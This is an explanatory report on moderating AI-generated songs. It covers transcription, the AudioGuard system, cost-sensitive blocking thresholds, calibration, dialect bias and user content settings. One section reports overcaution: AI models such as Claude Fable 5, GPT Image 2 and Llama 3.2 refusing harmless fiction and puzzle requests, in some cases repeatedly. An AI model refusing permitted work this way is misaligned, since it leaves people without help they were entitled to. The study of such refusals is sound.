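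*Double Entendre* (Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) tested five transcription models on songs in nine languages, some by human musicians and some generated with Suno v3.5. The three versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had much lower word error rates than the other two models, and Whisper large-v3 was generally the best. Whisper made slightly fewer errors on the Suno songs than on the human recordings. Its error rates were often lowest on Suno songs with human-written lyrics, perhaps because the synthetic voice pronounced the words more clearly.

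Suno has released several newer models since then, and a model that sings more like a human may also pronounce words less clearly. A company should measure the rate on its own generator, separately for each language and genre. This takes little work because the company already has the written lyrics for most songs.

The researchers also tried separating the voice from the instruments before transcribing, but this did not improve the results. That is a little surprising, since loud accompaniment masks a voice. The separation software may damage the voice, so transcribing a separate vocal track straight from the generator may still be worthwhile.

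How much transcription errors matter depends on what the company wants to find. In their other 2025 study, Frohmann and colleagues used transcripts to detect whether AI had written the lyrics. Their best detector had an average recall of 94.3 per cent with the correct lyrics and 90.7 per cent with transcripts. The loss was under one percentage point for English and almost nine for Japanese, and tidying up the transcripts did not help.

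A filter for threats can't count on such a small loss, because a threat may depend on a single word, while authorship shows in the style of a whole song, which a few wrong words hardly affect. If the singer promises "I'd never hurt you" and the transcript leaves out "never", that one error reverses the meaning but adds only half a percentage point to the error rate for a 200-word song. Names are a particular worry because a recogniser may turn an unusual surname into ordinary words, which hides who is being threatened.

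The company can reduce this problem by putting both the transcript and the approved lyrics through the lyrics check and comparing the decisions. Comparing the texts word by word would produce too many differences for a person to check in every song, about 20 in a 200-word song at a word error rate of 10 per cent. If both texts pass, the song goes ahead. If only the transcript fails, either the recogniser made a mistake or the singer sang something new, and a reviewer can listen to that line. This also works after a user has edited one word of a finished song. It doesn't work for words in uploaded audio, because the transcript is the only text.

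Software can detect particular words in a song without transcribing all the lyrics. Deezer's *Detecting explicit content in songs* describes a system from 2020 that finds keywords in the recording. The company wanted staff to be able to trace each decision to specific words, which helps when a musician complains. Deezer did not consider the system good enough to tag songs automatically. This type of system also has the main weakness of a word list, which is that it ignores what the words mean together.

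### AudioGuard: combining words and sound

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a system that checks the words and the sound of a recording separately, then combines the results. SoundGuard works directly on the audio and scores it for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, screams, sexual noises and break-ins. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper large-v3 and passes the text to a small language model, which the researchers trained to label it as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm, including hate, harassment, violence and terrorism.

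The system then applies rules that can each combine several thresholds. A rule lists some sound scores and some content scores, and applies only if every one of them reaches its own threshold:

(every listed sound score *s* ≥ its threshold *τ*) and (every listed content score *c* ≥ its threshold *τ*)

For example, a company might send a song to a reviewer if its gunfire and harassment scores are both at least 0.5. A western ballad with gunshots might score 0.9 for gunfire and 0.1 for harassment, and a rude song about a neighbour might score 0.0 and 0.7, so neither would be sent. A rap that harasses a real person over the sound of gunshots might score 0.8 and 0.7, and would be sent. The company can rank its rules, attach a different action to each, and change them without retraining either channel.

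This is a good way to treat sound in art, where gunfire alone means very little. Some of the obvious rules would still give wrong results. For example, a rule that flagged hateful words in a politician's voice would catch a fake recording meant to spread hatred, but also a parody that mocks the politician's own prejudice.

The researchers compared AudioGuard with large audio models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio, on seven sets of recordings. If a clip had both sound and content to judge, an answer counted as correct only if the system got both right, except in the row about words alone.

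| Measure | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, including imitated and child voices | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| Sounds without speech | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Tests on ElevenLabs-style voice generation | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Average over all seven sets | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
| Same speech clips, words alone | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.846 |
| Seconds per clip | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

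The large gap on speech comes almost entirely from recognising voices. On the words alone, AudioGuard and Gemini 3 performed almost equally. Gemini 3 also received only the names of the 15 categories, without definitions, so a detailed policy might have improved its score. A company that mainly cares about hateful lyrics would therefore gain little from AudioGuard's text channel. If it also worries about imitations of famous people, it would gain quite a lot from the sound channel.

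The researchers kept only the test clips on which all three reviewers agreed, which removed the borderline cases that cause most of the trouble in music. On the ElevenLabs tests, AudioGuard scores 0.890 for getting both sound and content right but only 0.790 for sound alone, which is impossible if both figures come from the same clips.

The text channel was trained only on English and was much weaker in other languages, with an F1 score of 0.862 in English, 0.678 in German and 0.562 in Hindi. It would check a German anti-immigrant song less reliably than an English one.

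Kang and colleagues report no test on singing. They drew their rules from podcast, video-call, chat and streaming platforms, and their clips contain speech and sound effects. Their closest test to music added background noise to speech, which lowered AudioGuard's accuracy from 0.832 to 0.793. A band is a harder background because it is loud throughout and keeps time with the voice. SoundGuard also builds on a model for recognising speakers, and people sound different when they sing. It might mistake a snare drum for a gunshot, or a metal singer's scream for a person in distress. A company could check for such errors by running the system on a few hundred ordinary songs and counting the false alarms, and it should do so before using AudioGuard to block anything.

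### The cost and delay of each check

Checking the text before generation prevents a recording of a threat from ever being made, which is a better reason to check early than saving computing. If a service refuses one song in a hundred, an early check saves at most 1 per cent of the computing used to make songs.

Checking the recording costs more because the system has to process minutes of sound, and the company pays for this on the 99 acceptable songs as well as the bad one. The user also has to wait for the check. To illustrate how to measure a generator's speed, Kim and colleagues describe one that makes 30 seconds of music in three seconds. At that rate, a three-minute song takes 18 seconds. Suppose the company splits the song into six pieces and checks them one after another, at the speeds Kang and colleagues measured per clip. AudioGuard would add about nine seconds, and Gemini 3 about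 19, which is longer than the song took to make.

These figures are rough because speed depends on clip length. The comparison also favours AudioGuard, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, while the times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include sending the audio over the internet. Checking the pieces at the same time would shorten the wait but would not reduce the amount of computing.

| Check | What it can catch | Delay for the user | Cost if the company refuses the song |
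|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An openly harmful request | Usually very short | The check only |
| Lyrics | Most threats, incitement and hate speech in words | Short, but longer with a large language model | The check and any automatic lyric-writing |
| Transcript of the recording | Words that were not in the approved lyrics | Several seconds or more | The check and the whole song |
| Sound of the recording | Voices, sound effects and melodies | Several seconds or more, alongside the transcript | The check and the whole song |

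A company on a tight budget could limit the sound check to songs that contain uploaded audio, that were rated borderline in the lyrics check, or that a user wants to publish. It should still check the transcript before a user first downloads a song or shares a link to it, because an unpublished threat can reach its victim. The delay need not bother ordinary users much, because they can listen to the song while the check runs and download or share it when the check finishes.

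## Measuring mistakes and choosing the blocking threshold

The right blocking threshold depends on how bad a false block is compared with a miss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which applies to songs as well as to the loans and card payments Elkan had in mind.

### The rule for blocking

Let *p* be the probability that a song is harmful, *F* the cost of a false block and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the song is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is *p* × *M*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

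*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the rule:

block when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. A song just above the 4.8 per cent threshold is probably fine. Out of every 21 such songs, the company blocks 20 acceptable ones to stop one harmful one. It accepted that ratio when it decided that a miss was 20 times as bad. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

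Only the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes matters, so they need not be measured in money. That ratio is very different for a threat and for something merely offensive. If the filter misses the song about the classmate and the knife, she may be afraid to leave the house, while a songwriter whose similar song is wrongly blocked often only has to change a surname. Treating the miss as 20 or even 100 times as bad as the false block seems reasonable. If the filter misses an obscene break-up rap, some adults hear swearing. A company might well decide that blocking a good rap is four times as bad as that, which puts the threshold at 4/5, or 80 per cent. With these ratios, the filter should block a song with a 10 per cent chance of being a threat but allow one with a 10 per cent chance of being too explicit.

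The threshold also depends on what the company does when a song exceeds it. Asking a user to remove a street name burdens them much less than refusing the song, so the company can ask at a lower probability.

### Why the score has to be calibrated

The rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a song filter is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 songs with a score of 0.8 should be harmful.

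One common reason for a mismatch is that developers train classifiers on collections in which harmful examples are far more common than in real life. Elkan worked out the correction. If half the training songs were harmful, *s* is the score and *b* is the share of harmful songs among real requests, then

*p* = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose that 0.2 per cent of real requests are harmful. A request that scores 0.9 then has only a 1.8 per cent probability of being harmful. A company that wants to block at a probability of 4.8 per cent must set the raw-score threshold at about 0.96. Setting it at 0.048 would block an enormous number of good songs. The correction assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training collection and that only the proportion of harmful songs has changed.

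The same problem affects published results. *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) tested a classifier on the lyrics of 190 songs, 40.5 per cent of them sexist, and 73 per cent of the songs it flagged were sexist. If only one song in 20 had been sexist, that 73 per cent would have fallen to about 17 per cent with the same classifier and threshold.

Guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, also have calibration problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 10.5 points on one chatbot's text and 49.4 points on another's. A song company therefore can't rely on calibration figures from somebody else's data. Newer models still have this problem. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate in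 *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but their confidence scores were less reliable. Qwen3Guard made many more of its errors with over 90 per cent confidence than the best-calibrated model did, and moving the threshold does little to prevent such errors.

Asking a model to reason before it decides can make this worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) allowed a safety classifier to flag at most 1 per cent of harmless texts. It caught 40.0 per cent of unsafe texts when it answered directly, but 13.8 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1. In one case, a harmless text's "unsafe" score rose from 9 to 99 per cent as the model reasoned. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8 per cent of a reasoning guard's scores were at one extreme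 or the other, which leaves almost no scores in between for setting a threshold. A company that wants quoted lines and reasons for its reviewers could take the score from a direct answer and ask for the explanation separately.

Calibration is often easy to improve. Na's guard, which gives no reasons, had an average gap of 4.3 points, and adjusting a single number cut it to 1.5. The company needs a few thousand of its own songs, judged by people, to make such an adjustment.

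### A million requests

In this invented example, a service receives one million requests, and 2,000 of them (0.2 per cent) would produce a harmful song. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful songs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the acceptable ones.

The filter catches 1,900 harmful songs and misses 100. It also flags 2 per cent of the 998,000 acceptable songs, which is 19,960. Only about 9 per cent of the 21,860 flagged songs are harmful, because harmful songs are so rare. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The filter makes the right decision 98 per cent of the time, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

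This filter stops 1,900 harmful songs but makes 19,960 false blocks, or about 10.5 for each harmful song stopped. Whether it is worth using depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the filter is well worth using. For mild offence, where a miss may be less bad than a false block, the company would do better to switch it off.

Checking the flagged songs again changes the figures a great deal. Suppose a second classifier confirms 90 per cent of the harmful songs it receives and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the acceptable ones, and that human reviewers judge 95 per cent of each kind correctly. The last column counts a false block as 1 and a miss as 20, and leaves out wages.

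| Arrangement | Harmful songs stopped | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocked songs that are harmful | Songs staff must hear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | – | 0 | 40,000 |
| First filter only | 1,900 | 100 | 19,960 | 9% | 0 | 21,960 |
| First filter, then second classifier | 1,710 | 290 | 1,996 | 46% | 0 | 7,796 |
| First filter, then human review | 1,805 | 195 | 998 | 64% | 21,860 | 4,898 |
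| Both classifiers, then human review | 1,625 | 375 | 100 | 94% | 3,706 | 7,600 |

The last arrangement blocks very few good songs, but it has the most misses of any, because each further check is another chance to release a harmful song by mistake. At three minutes a song, it needs about 185 hours of listening, compared with nearly 1,100 if people hear everything the first filter flags. The ranking also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. If a miss were 200 times as bad, the first filter would do about as well alone as with human review.

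Staff don't need to hear every song. Suppose that a review counts a fifth as much as a false block and that reviewers are always right. Releasing a song without review is then best when *p* is below 1 per cent, blocking it without review is best above 80 per cent, and a person should hear the songs in between. Na tested something similar on text and images. When the guard left the least certain half of the cases undecided, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. This works much better with calibrated scores. In *UniGuard* (2026), a calibrated guard could decide roughly three-quarters of the test cases by itself, compared with only about two-fifths for an uncalibrated one.

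Two of the assumptions are optimistic. The first is that the second classifier's mistakes are independent of the first's. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports substantial agreement between two popular guard models, with a kappa of 0.60, while a third, Llama Guard, agreed less with them. Some of that agreement comes from both models being right, but a company should still test its second classifier on songs the first has already flagged, since it will receive only those.

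Suppose a service screens one million songs, of which 2,000 are harmful. At the 40 per cent catch rate and 1 per cent false alarm rate that Chegini and colleagues measured, it would stop 800 harmful songs, miss 1,200 and wrongly flag 9,980 harmless ones. They tested chatbot requests and replies, not lyrics, so a song filter might do better or worse.

In practice, the company will struggle to count its misses. In the example, the first filter releases 978,140 songs, and about one in 9,800 of them is harmful. If staff check a random thousand, they will probably find none and may conclude that the filter is perfect. They will learn more by also sampling heavily from songs that scored just below the threshold.

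### A fair test set

A test made of obviously vile songs and obviously sweet ones would flatter any filter. It is better to use pairs that share their violent words and differ in harm. HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences, does this with slurs and swear words, and a song company could write pairs like these:

| Shared material | Acceptable song | Harmful song |
|---|---|---|
| A drowning | A prisoner sings about an invented sweetheart | The same verses with a living woman's name and street |
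| A hostel fire | A lament for the victims of a past arson attack | A hymn that asks listeners to start a fire on Saturday |
| Insults about immigrants | A music-hall number in which the bigot locks himself out | The insults alone, as a singalong chorus |

The filter should get credit for a pair only if it releases the first song and blocks the second. A filter that reacts to the shared words will get every pair wrong. The set also needs threats and hate that contain no violent or abusive words, because otherwise a filter could pass by spotting vocabulary. If two songs differ only in who sends them to whom, the test has to supply that information, since no filter can tell identical lyrics apart without it.

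*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) sets out further requirements for testing across languages. Native speakers should write or check the examples, because translated text isn't how people talk, and the set should include text that mixes languages or writes a language in another script. Testers should report both false alarms and misses for every language, with the number of cases behind each figure. For songs, they should do the same for every genre. Ready-made material is scarce. Kaur and colleagues knew of no earlier public dataset that combined Punjabi lyrics, detailed toxicity labels and the source recordings. Even native speakers often disagree about lyrics, so the company should keep each person's judgement, not just the majority's.

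Small test sets can show differences between languages that don't exist and miss ones that do. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages. With 100 examples per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 points by chance. Detecting one language that is 10 points worse takes about 200 examples per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These sample sizes apply separately to harmful and acceptable songs.

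Measuring rare mistakes accurately takes even more test songs. If a filter wrongly blocks 4 of 200 acceptable songs, the measured rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.8 and 5 per cent. On a million acceptable requests, that would mean between about 8,000 and 50,000 false blocks.

Testers can also change one detail and keep everything else the same. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) swapped the name of one social group for another in neutral sentences. A song company could submit the same verse labeled as country, rap and metal, much as psychologists have done with human readers, or have a speaker of another dialect rewrite it. If the score changes, the filter is reacting to something other than the harm.

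### Dialect and genre

The best-known bias in these systems concerns African American English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the data. When told which dialect a tweet was probably in, annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

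Later tests show that the problem persists in some tools. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Ghimire argues that the seemingly neutral threshold does more harm than the biased score, because it turns the score into discrimination. An extra tenth of a point can indeed push a song over the threshold and get it blocked, but moving the threshold for everyone doesn't remove the bias.

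In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators, which take typed requests much as song generators do. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 requests in five dialects. The table covers the open-source filter NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation tool.

| Variety of English | Harmless requests NSFW-T blocked | Harmful requests OpenAI's tool caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
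| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked twice as many harmless requests when they were written in African American English. OpenAI's tool almost never blocked a harmless request in any dialect, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones in most of them. So the old finding does not hold for every filter, and dialect speakers can be less protected from harmful content as well as wrongly blocked. Random typos barely changed NSFW-T's false alarms, which suggests that it reacts to the dialects themselves and not to unusual spelling in general. However, a machine wrote the dialect versions, and real speakers might write quite differently.

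The researchers also retrained a filter of the same type. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 68 per cent when the training data was all in standard English, and above 99 per cent when just 1 per cent of the data was in dialect. But the test requests came from the same machine translation as the training data, so a real song service should expect a smaller gain.

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. The services also over-blocked reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, both of which a protest song may well contain. Error rates depended heavily on the material. In a collection of subtle hate, Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless texts and missed 75.4 per cent of hateful ones. On short, openly hateful posts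 and their harmless counterparts, it wrongly flagged 42.3 per cent and missed 20.6 per cent. A threshold that suits other kinds of writing may therefore work very badly for lyrics.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. Their harmless examples resembled hate speech, and some quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. Their hateful examples contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows the two strongest systems.

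| Language | Harmless flagged: Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged: PolyGuard | Hate missed: Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 65.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both systems let through far more hate in Hindi than in English. Measuring only false alarms would hide this, because both systems' false alarm rates are lowest in Hindi. Bigger models don't fix the problem. In nine languages, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard was much better than a small version at separating hate from text that only resembles it, but it was barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

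These figures are worse than ordinary use would produce, because the examples are deliberately difficult and the two systems were built to judge requests to chatbots. Sabadin and Harding also work for a company that makes this kind of safety software. But native speakers who labelled the same examples did reliably better than the systems in 51 of 55 comparisons.

None of these studies used songs. The nearest evidence on genre is the automatically compiled list of explicit words that was half rap slang, so a company whose users write a lot of rap has good reason to run its own test. Sound may help a little. Bell, Meglioli and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* that classifiers with access to the speech were less biased against mentions of social groups than text-only classifiers, especially in ambiguous cases, though this may not hold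 for singing.

### Harmless requests that AI systems refuse

Researchers measure needless refusal with collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 on nearly 6,000 harmless requests, mostly from such collections. The models answered almost everything in the classic collections, so those tests now reveal little about needless refusal. Jordan counted refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's safety classifier. An AI music company should do the same, because the two problems need different fixes.

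AI systems also refuse harmless requests for fiction, though the evidence is mostly individual examples. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI systems on tasks for designers of interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts, including two about puzzles, as "violative cyber content", and kept refusing when the researchers tried again. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. The benchmark also rates music from Suno, Udio and other generators, but all the refusals it describes came from text and image models.

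Earlier cases show similar confusion. In *MMDT* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.2 declined to write a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse because it classified the request as sexually explicit. A comedian in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, her own group, and got a lecture on respect, while another participant got a monologue from the perspective of a white man. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a substantial share of 3,309 GPT-written synopses of popular American television shows, and that the share varied by genre.

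These examples show what goes wrong, but not how often a songwriter will run into it. Song companies could work that out from their logs, but none of this research draws on error rates from Suno, Udio, ElevenLabs or any other song company, and it is unclear whether any of them publishes such figures. The error rate claimed for Tidal's detector is for recognising AI-made recordings, not hateful ones. A useful disclosure would include false blocks and misses for each category of harm, by language and genre, and the company's method for estimating them.

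### Who decides what a mistake costs

Someone has to decide how heavily to weigh a miss relative to a false block, and the company is badly placed to do it alone because some of the harm from both errors falls on other people. A missed threat can bring a lawsuit and damaging headlines, while a false block usually annoys one subscriber, who may not complain. A company that follows its own interests will therefore tend to give false blocks too little weight, at least for the kinds of harm that make the news, and it may neglect hate in languages its managers don't read.

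A platform would do better to ask people who have been threatened how bad a miss is, ask musicians how bad a false block is, and publish the ratio it chooses between the two for each category. Suppliers of moderation software could also help by giving customers better guidance on setting thresholds, as Hartmann and colleagues recommend. Jigsaw, one such supplier, advises against leaving decisions entirely to its software.

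People also disagree about how much an AI-made song matters to the person who asked for it. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that platforms should apply the same rules to harmful content whether or not its maker used AI, but also discusses the view that text a user generates with a language model isn't the user's own speech. A company can avoid settling this in general by considering how much of the song the user wrote. Someone who wrote every line and had a machine sing it loses as much from a false block as any other songwriter, while someone who typed a six-word prompt loses much less because they can easily type another.

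A company that blocks songs automatically has to weigh misses against false blocks. With a calibrated score, any threshold *t* treats a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false block. A manager who picks 0.9 because it sounds strict enough has decided, probably without noticing, that a false block is nine times as bad as a miss. Many artists would reject the whole calculation. They might say that a protest song can't be worth a twentieth of a threat because the two have no common unit, and that nobody can know in advance which blocked song would have mattered. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people dispute it.

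The objection is still right that the formula leaves out who is wrongly blocked. It gives the same total whether 19,960 false blocks are spread across all users or fall mostly on young rappers who write in African American English, and the second is plainly worse. The company should therefore add safeguards to the formula. It could refuse to launch a filter whose false-block rate for any dialect or genre is far above the average, and it could require a person to listen to any satire or protest song before the service makes a final decision to refuse it.

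## Settings for users and limits for minors

A content setting records what a user has agreed to hear. A user who turns on swearing accepts the risk of being offended and can turn it off again. But a classmate whose name and street appear in a song about a knife hasn't agreed to anything and can't change the setting, and no one else can consent to the threat on the classmate's behalf.

Swearing, sexual detail and gore mostly affect the listener, who can therefore choose a level for each. Threats, incitement and hate speech harm other people, whatever settings the listener has chosen. A threat frightens its victim, a call to burn down a hostel endangers the residents, and a singalong that calls the followers of one religion vermin degrades them. These three categories therefore belong to the fixed floor, the set of prohibitions that no user setting can switch off.

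Whether users can adjust a limit should depend on who the song would harm, which can differ between songs on the same subject. An adjustable level can cover a sexual song about an invented lover, but the same song about a real schoolteacher has to fall under the floor because it would humiliate her. Songs between friends are harder to judge. Two boys who trade insults in rhyme may both enjoy a diss track that ends in a death threat. The target's agreement might well be enough to allow the track, but a setting on the other boy's account doesn't show that the target agreed.

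Users can always ask for more filtering than the floor requires. Someone who is tired of songs about immigration might hide both the Dutch song against asylum centres and the music-hall satire of a bigot, and both would stay available to everyone else. The floor doesn't set the confidence threshold at which a classifier blocks a song, so the company still has to choose one.

### Songs that nobody else hears

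The argument for filtering is weakest for a song that never leaves its maker's account. If a man generates a singalong that calls a group of people vermin, plays it alone and deletes it, those people will never know. A threat needs a recipient, which is why an appeal court reversed the conviction of an Illinois student who had left a page of violent lyrics in his car. A private song can also help its maker. A woman might feel better after making a song about killing the ex-husband who beat her, with his full name in the chorus.

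The company could answer that it made the recording. Unlike a notebook, a song generator helps its user make a threat by supplying the voice, the tune and perhaps the words, and a company may decline that work as a printer may decline a leaflet. This is a fair reason to refuse a request, but a company could use it to refuse any song, including a murder ballad.

The service should block threats even in private songs, because a song stops being private as soon as its maker sends someone the link, and the service can't tell beforehand which ones will be shared. This restricts the woman very little, since she can keep nearly every word and leave out the surname. The service shouldn't penalize her for a blocked draft, because it hasn't reached anyone it could frighten.

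Deciding whether to block private hate speech is harder. A songwriter developing a racist narrator needs ugly drafts, and may not add the joke that turns the song against the narrator until the end. The service can generate such a draft but disable downloads and link sharing until the song no longer endorses the abuse. If the user only ever wants the abuse, a refusal is still reasonable, because anyone can record the song by holding a phone up to the speaker. If a service could truly prevent such leaks, the case for blocking would be weak. BandLab is stricter and removes content that breaks its rules whether the user posted it publicly or privately.

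### The controls that exist now

Google lets developers who build apps on its language model, Gemini, adjust the filter. *Safety settings* lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past filters. Developers can set a level for any of these categories. The filter rates the probability that a request or reply belongs in the category as negligible, low, medium or high, and compares that rating with the level.

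| Level | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing in that category |
| Block few | High probability only |
| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability |

If the filter blocks something, the app receives an error code instead of the content. In current models, the filter is off for any category the developer hasn't set, because Google considers the model's own training sufficient for most uses.

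These levels sit above a layer that no developer can change. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what that layer covers. For cloud customers, Google's *Safety and content filters* adds personally identifiable information, which might include the classmate's street.

Google fixes some protections and lets developers adjust others, but the division suits songs poorly. A developer can switch off the hate speech filter, yet no category covers swearing or graphic violence, which songwriters would most want to adjust. Switching off the filter removes the check, but Google's general policy still bans hate speech. This arrangement makes sense for a developer whose app has to analyse hateful posts, but it would make little sense as a set of options for people who want songs.

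The levels also rank content by how likely it is to be unsafe, when a listener needs them to rank it by severity. Google warns that "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the slashing worse. A parent who turns violence down wants less bloody songs, but a control based on probability might remove the punch and keep the slashing. A song service should define its levels by severity. For violence, the levels could separate songs where the killing happens out of sight, songs that describe it, and songs that dwell on the injuries.

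Google does not seem to offer developers or songwriters this choice for its music models. According to Google, safety filters check every prompt for Lyria 3.5, and the guide mentions no filter level that a developer can change.

Streaming services offer a simpler control. The record company or distributor marks a track as explicit when delivering it, and the service shows an "E" beside the title. If a Spotify listener turns off explicit content, the app greys out those tracks and skips them. The manager of a family plan can control this setting for other members. Parents can restrict Apple Music in a similar way through the iPhone's Screen Time settings.

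One switch covers swearing, sex and violence, so a parent who objects to gore but not swearing can't block only the gore. The switch also depends on the explicit tag, which many songs with sexual content lack. A racist song in polite language will usually still play, because the tag isn't meant to mark racism.

### What people want from settings

The research on such settings comes from social media, where they control which of other people's posts a user sees. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 users in eight countries. They built a mock feed of 30 Twitter comments with four controls: an on/off switch for "toxicity", a word filter, a slider that removed the most toxic comments first, and another that removed a growing share of toxic comments at random. Each user tried all four while thinking aloud.

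All 24 participants, ten of them students, agreed that platforms should take down calls to violence for all users. That supports a minimum filter that users can't turn off, though the group was small. But one participant, a stand-up comedian who had received rape threats, did not want platforms to suppress threatening posts, because they could warn her of an attack. A song service can take down a threatening song and still address her concern by keeping a copy as evidence and telling the victim, if it can reach her.

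Most participants worried about filtering too much, and many could not work out what the controls did. They did not know what "toxic" meant or why one insult ranked above another, and one thought the five levels could be cut to three. Two found that the on/off switch left a feed too cheerful. It helped to show examples of what each level removed, but people then had to read the comments they wanted to avoid. Several participants resented the effort, including one who used social media to relax over lunch and said "this is supposed to be fun!"

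Vague labels cause the same trouble on other platforms. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), a participant complained that Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag "could be anything". A song service would do better to use labels such as "swearing", "sexual detail" and "graphic injuries" than "mature". It could also play a few seconds of music at each level to anyone who asks.

The wording of a slider matters too. In 2021 the chip company Intel showed Bleep, a tool that filters abuse out of voice chat in games, with a slider for each kind of abuse. Critics were appalled that users could turn racism up and down. Jhaver and colleagues point out that similar sliders on Twitch, a live-streaming service, caused less anger, perhaps because turning them up increases the filtering. The critics would have a stronger case against a racism slider on a song generator, because the generator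 would be making new racist songs, while Bleep only let through what other players were already saying.

*Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Zhang, 2023) reports a survey of 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. The survey found support for both platform moderation and individual control.

| Content | Supported removal for everyone | Supported personal settings | Chose personal settings over removal |
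|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

The last column is weaker evidence against a fixed floor for hate speech than it first appears. A slight majority would rather choose for themselves, but that majority includes anyone who wanted no moderation at all, because "no moderation" was one of the personal settings. The survey also put threats and gory depictions in the same category of violent content, so it can't show whether people would accept a fixed rule for a threat and a setting for a murder ballad, which is the division that matters for songs.

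Jhaver and Zhang found that people who thought a kind of content strongly influenced others were more likely to prefer removing it for everyone. This resembles the consent argument, although the study asked about influence on other viewers, not harm to the people attacked. Most people across the countries surveyed want restrictions on physical threats, according to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*.

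People targeted by hate speech want more options than hearing it or removing it. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed activists in Germany three times about a hypothetical Instagram filter, using the group's answers and suggestions to develop each new round. Of the 58 who started, 40 finished. All 40 wanted a filter for comments, and 87.5 per cent wanted one for Reels, the short videos that start playing without warning.

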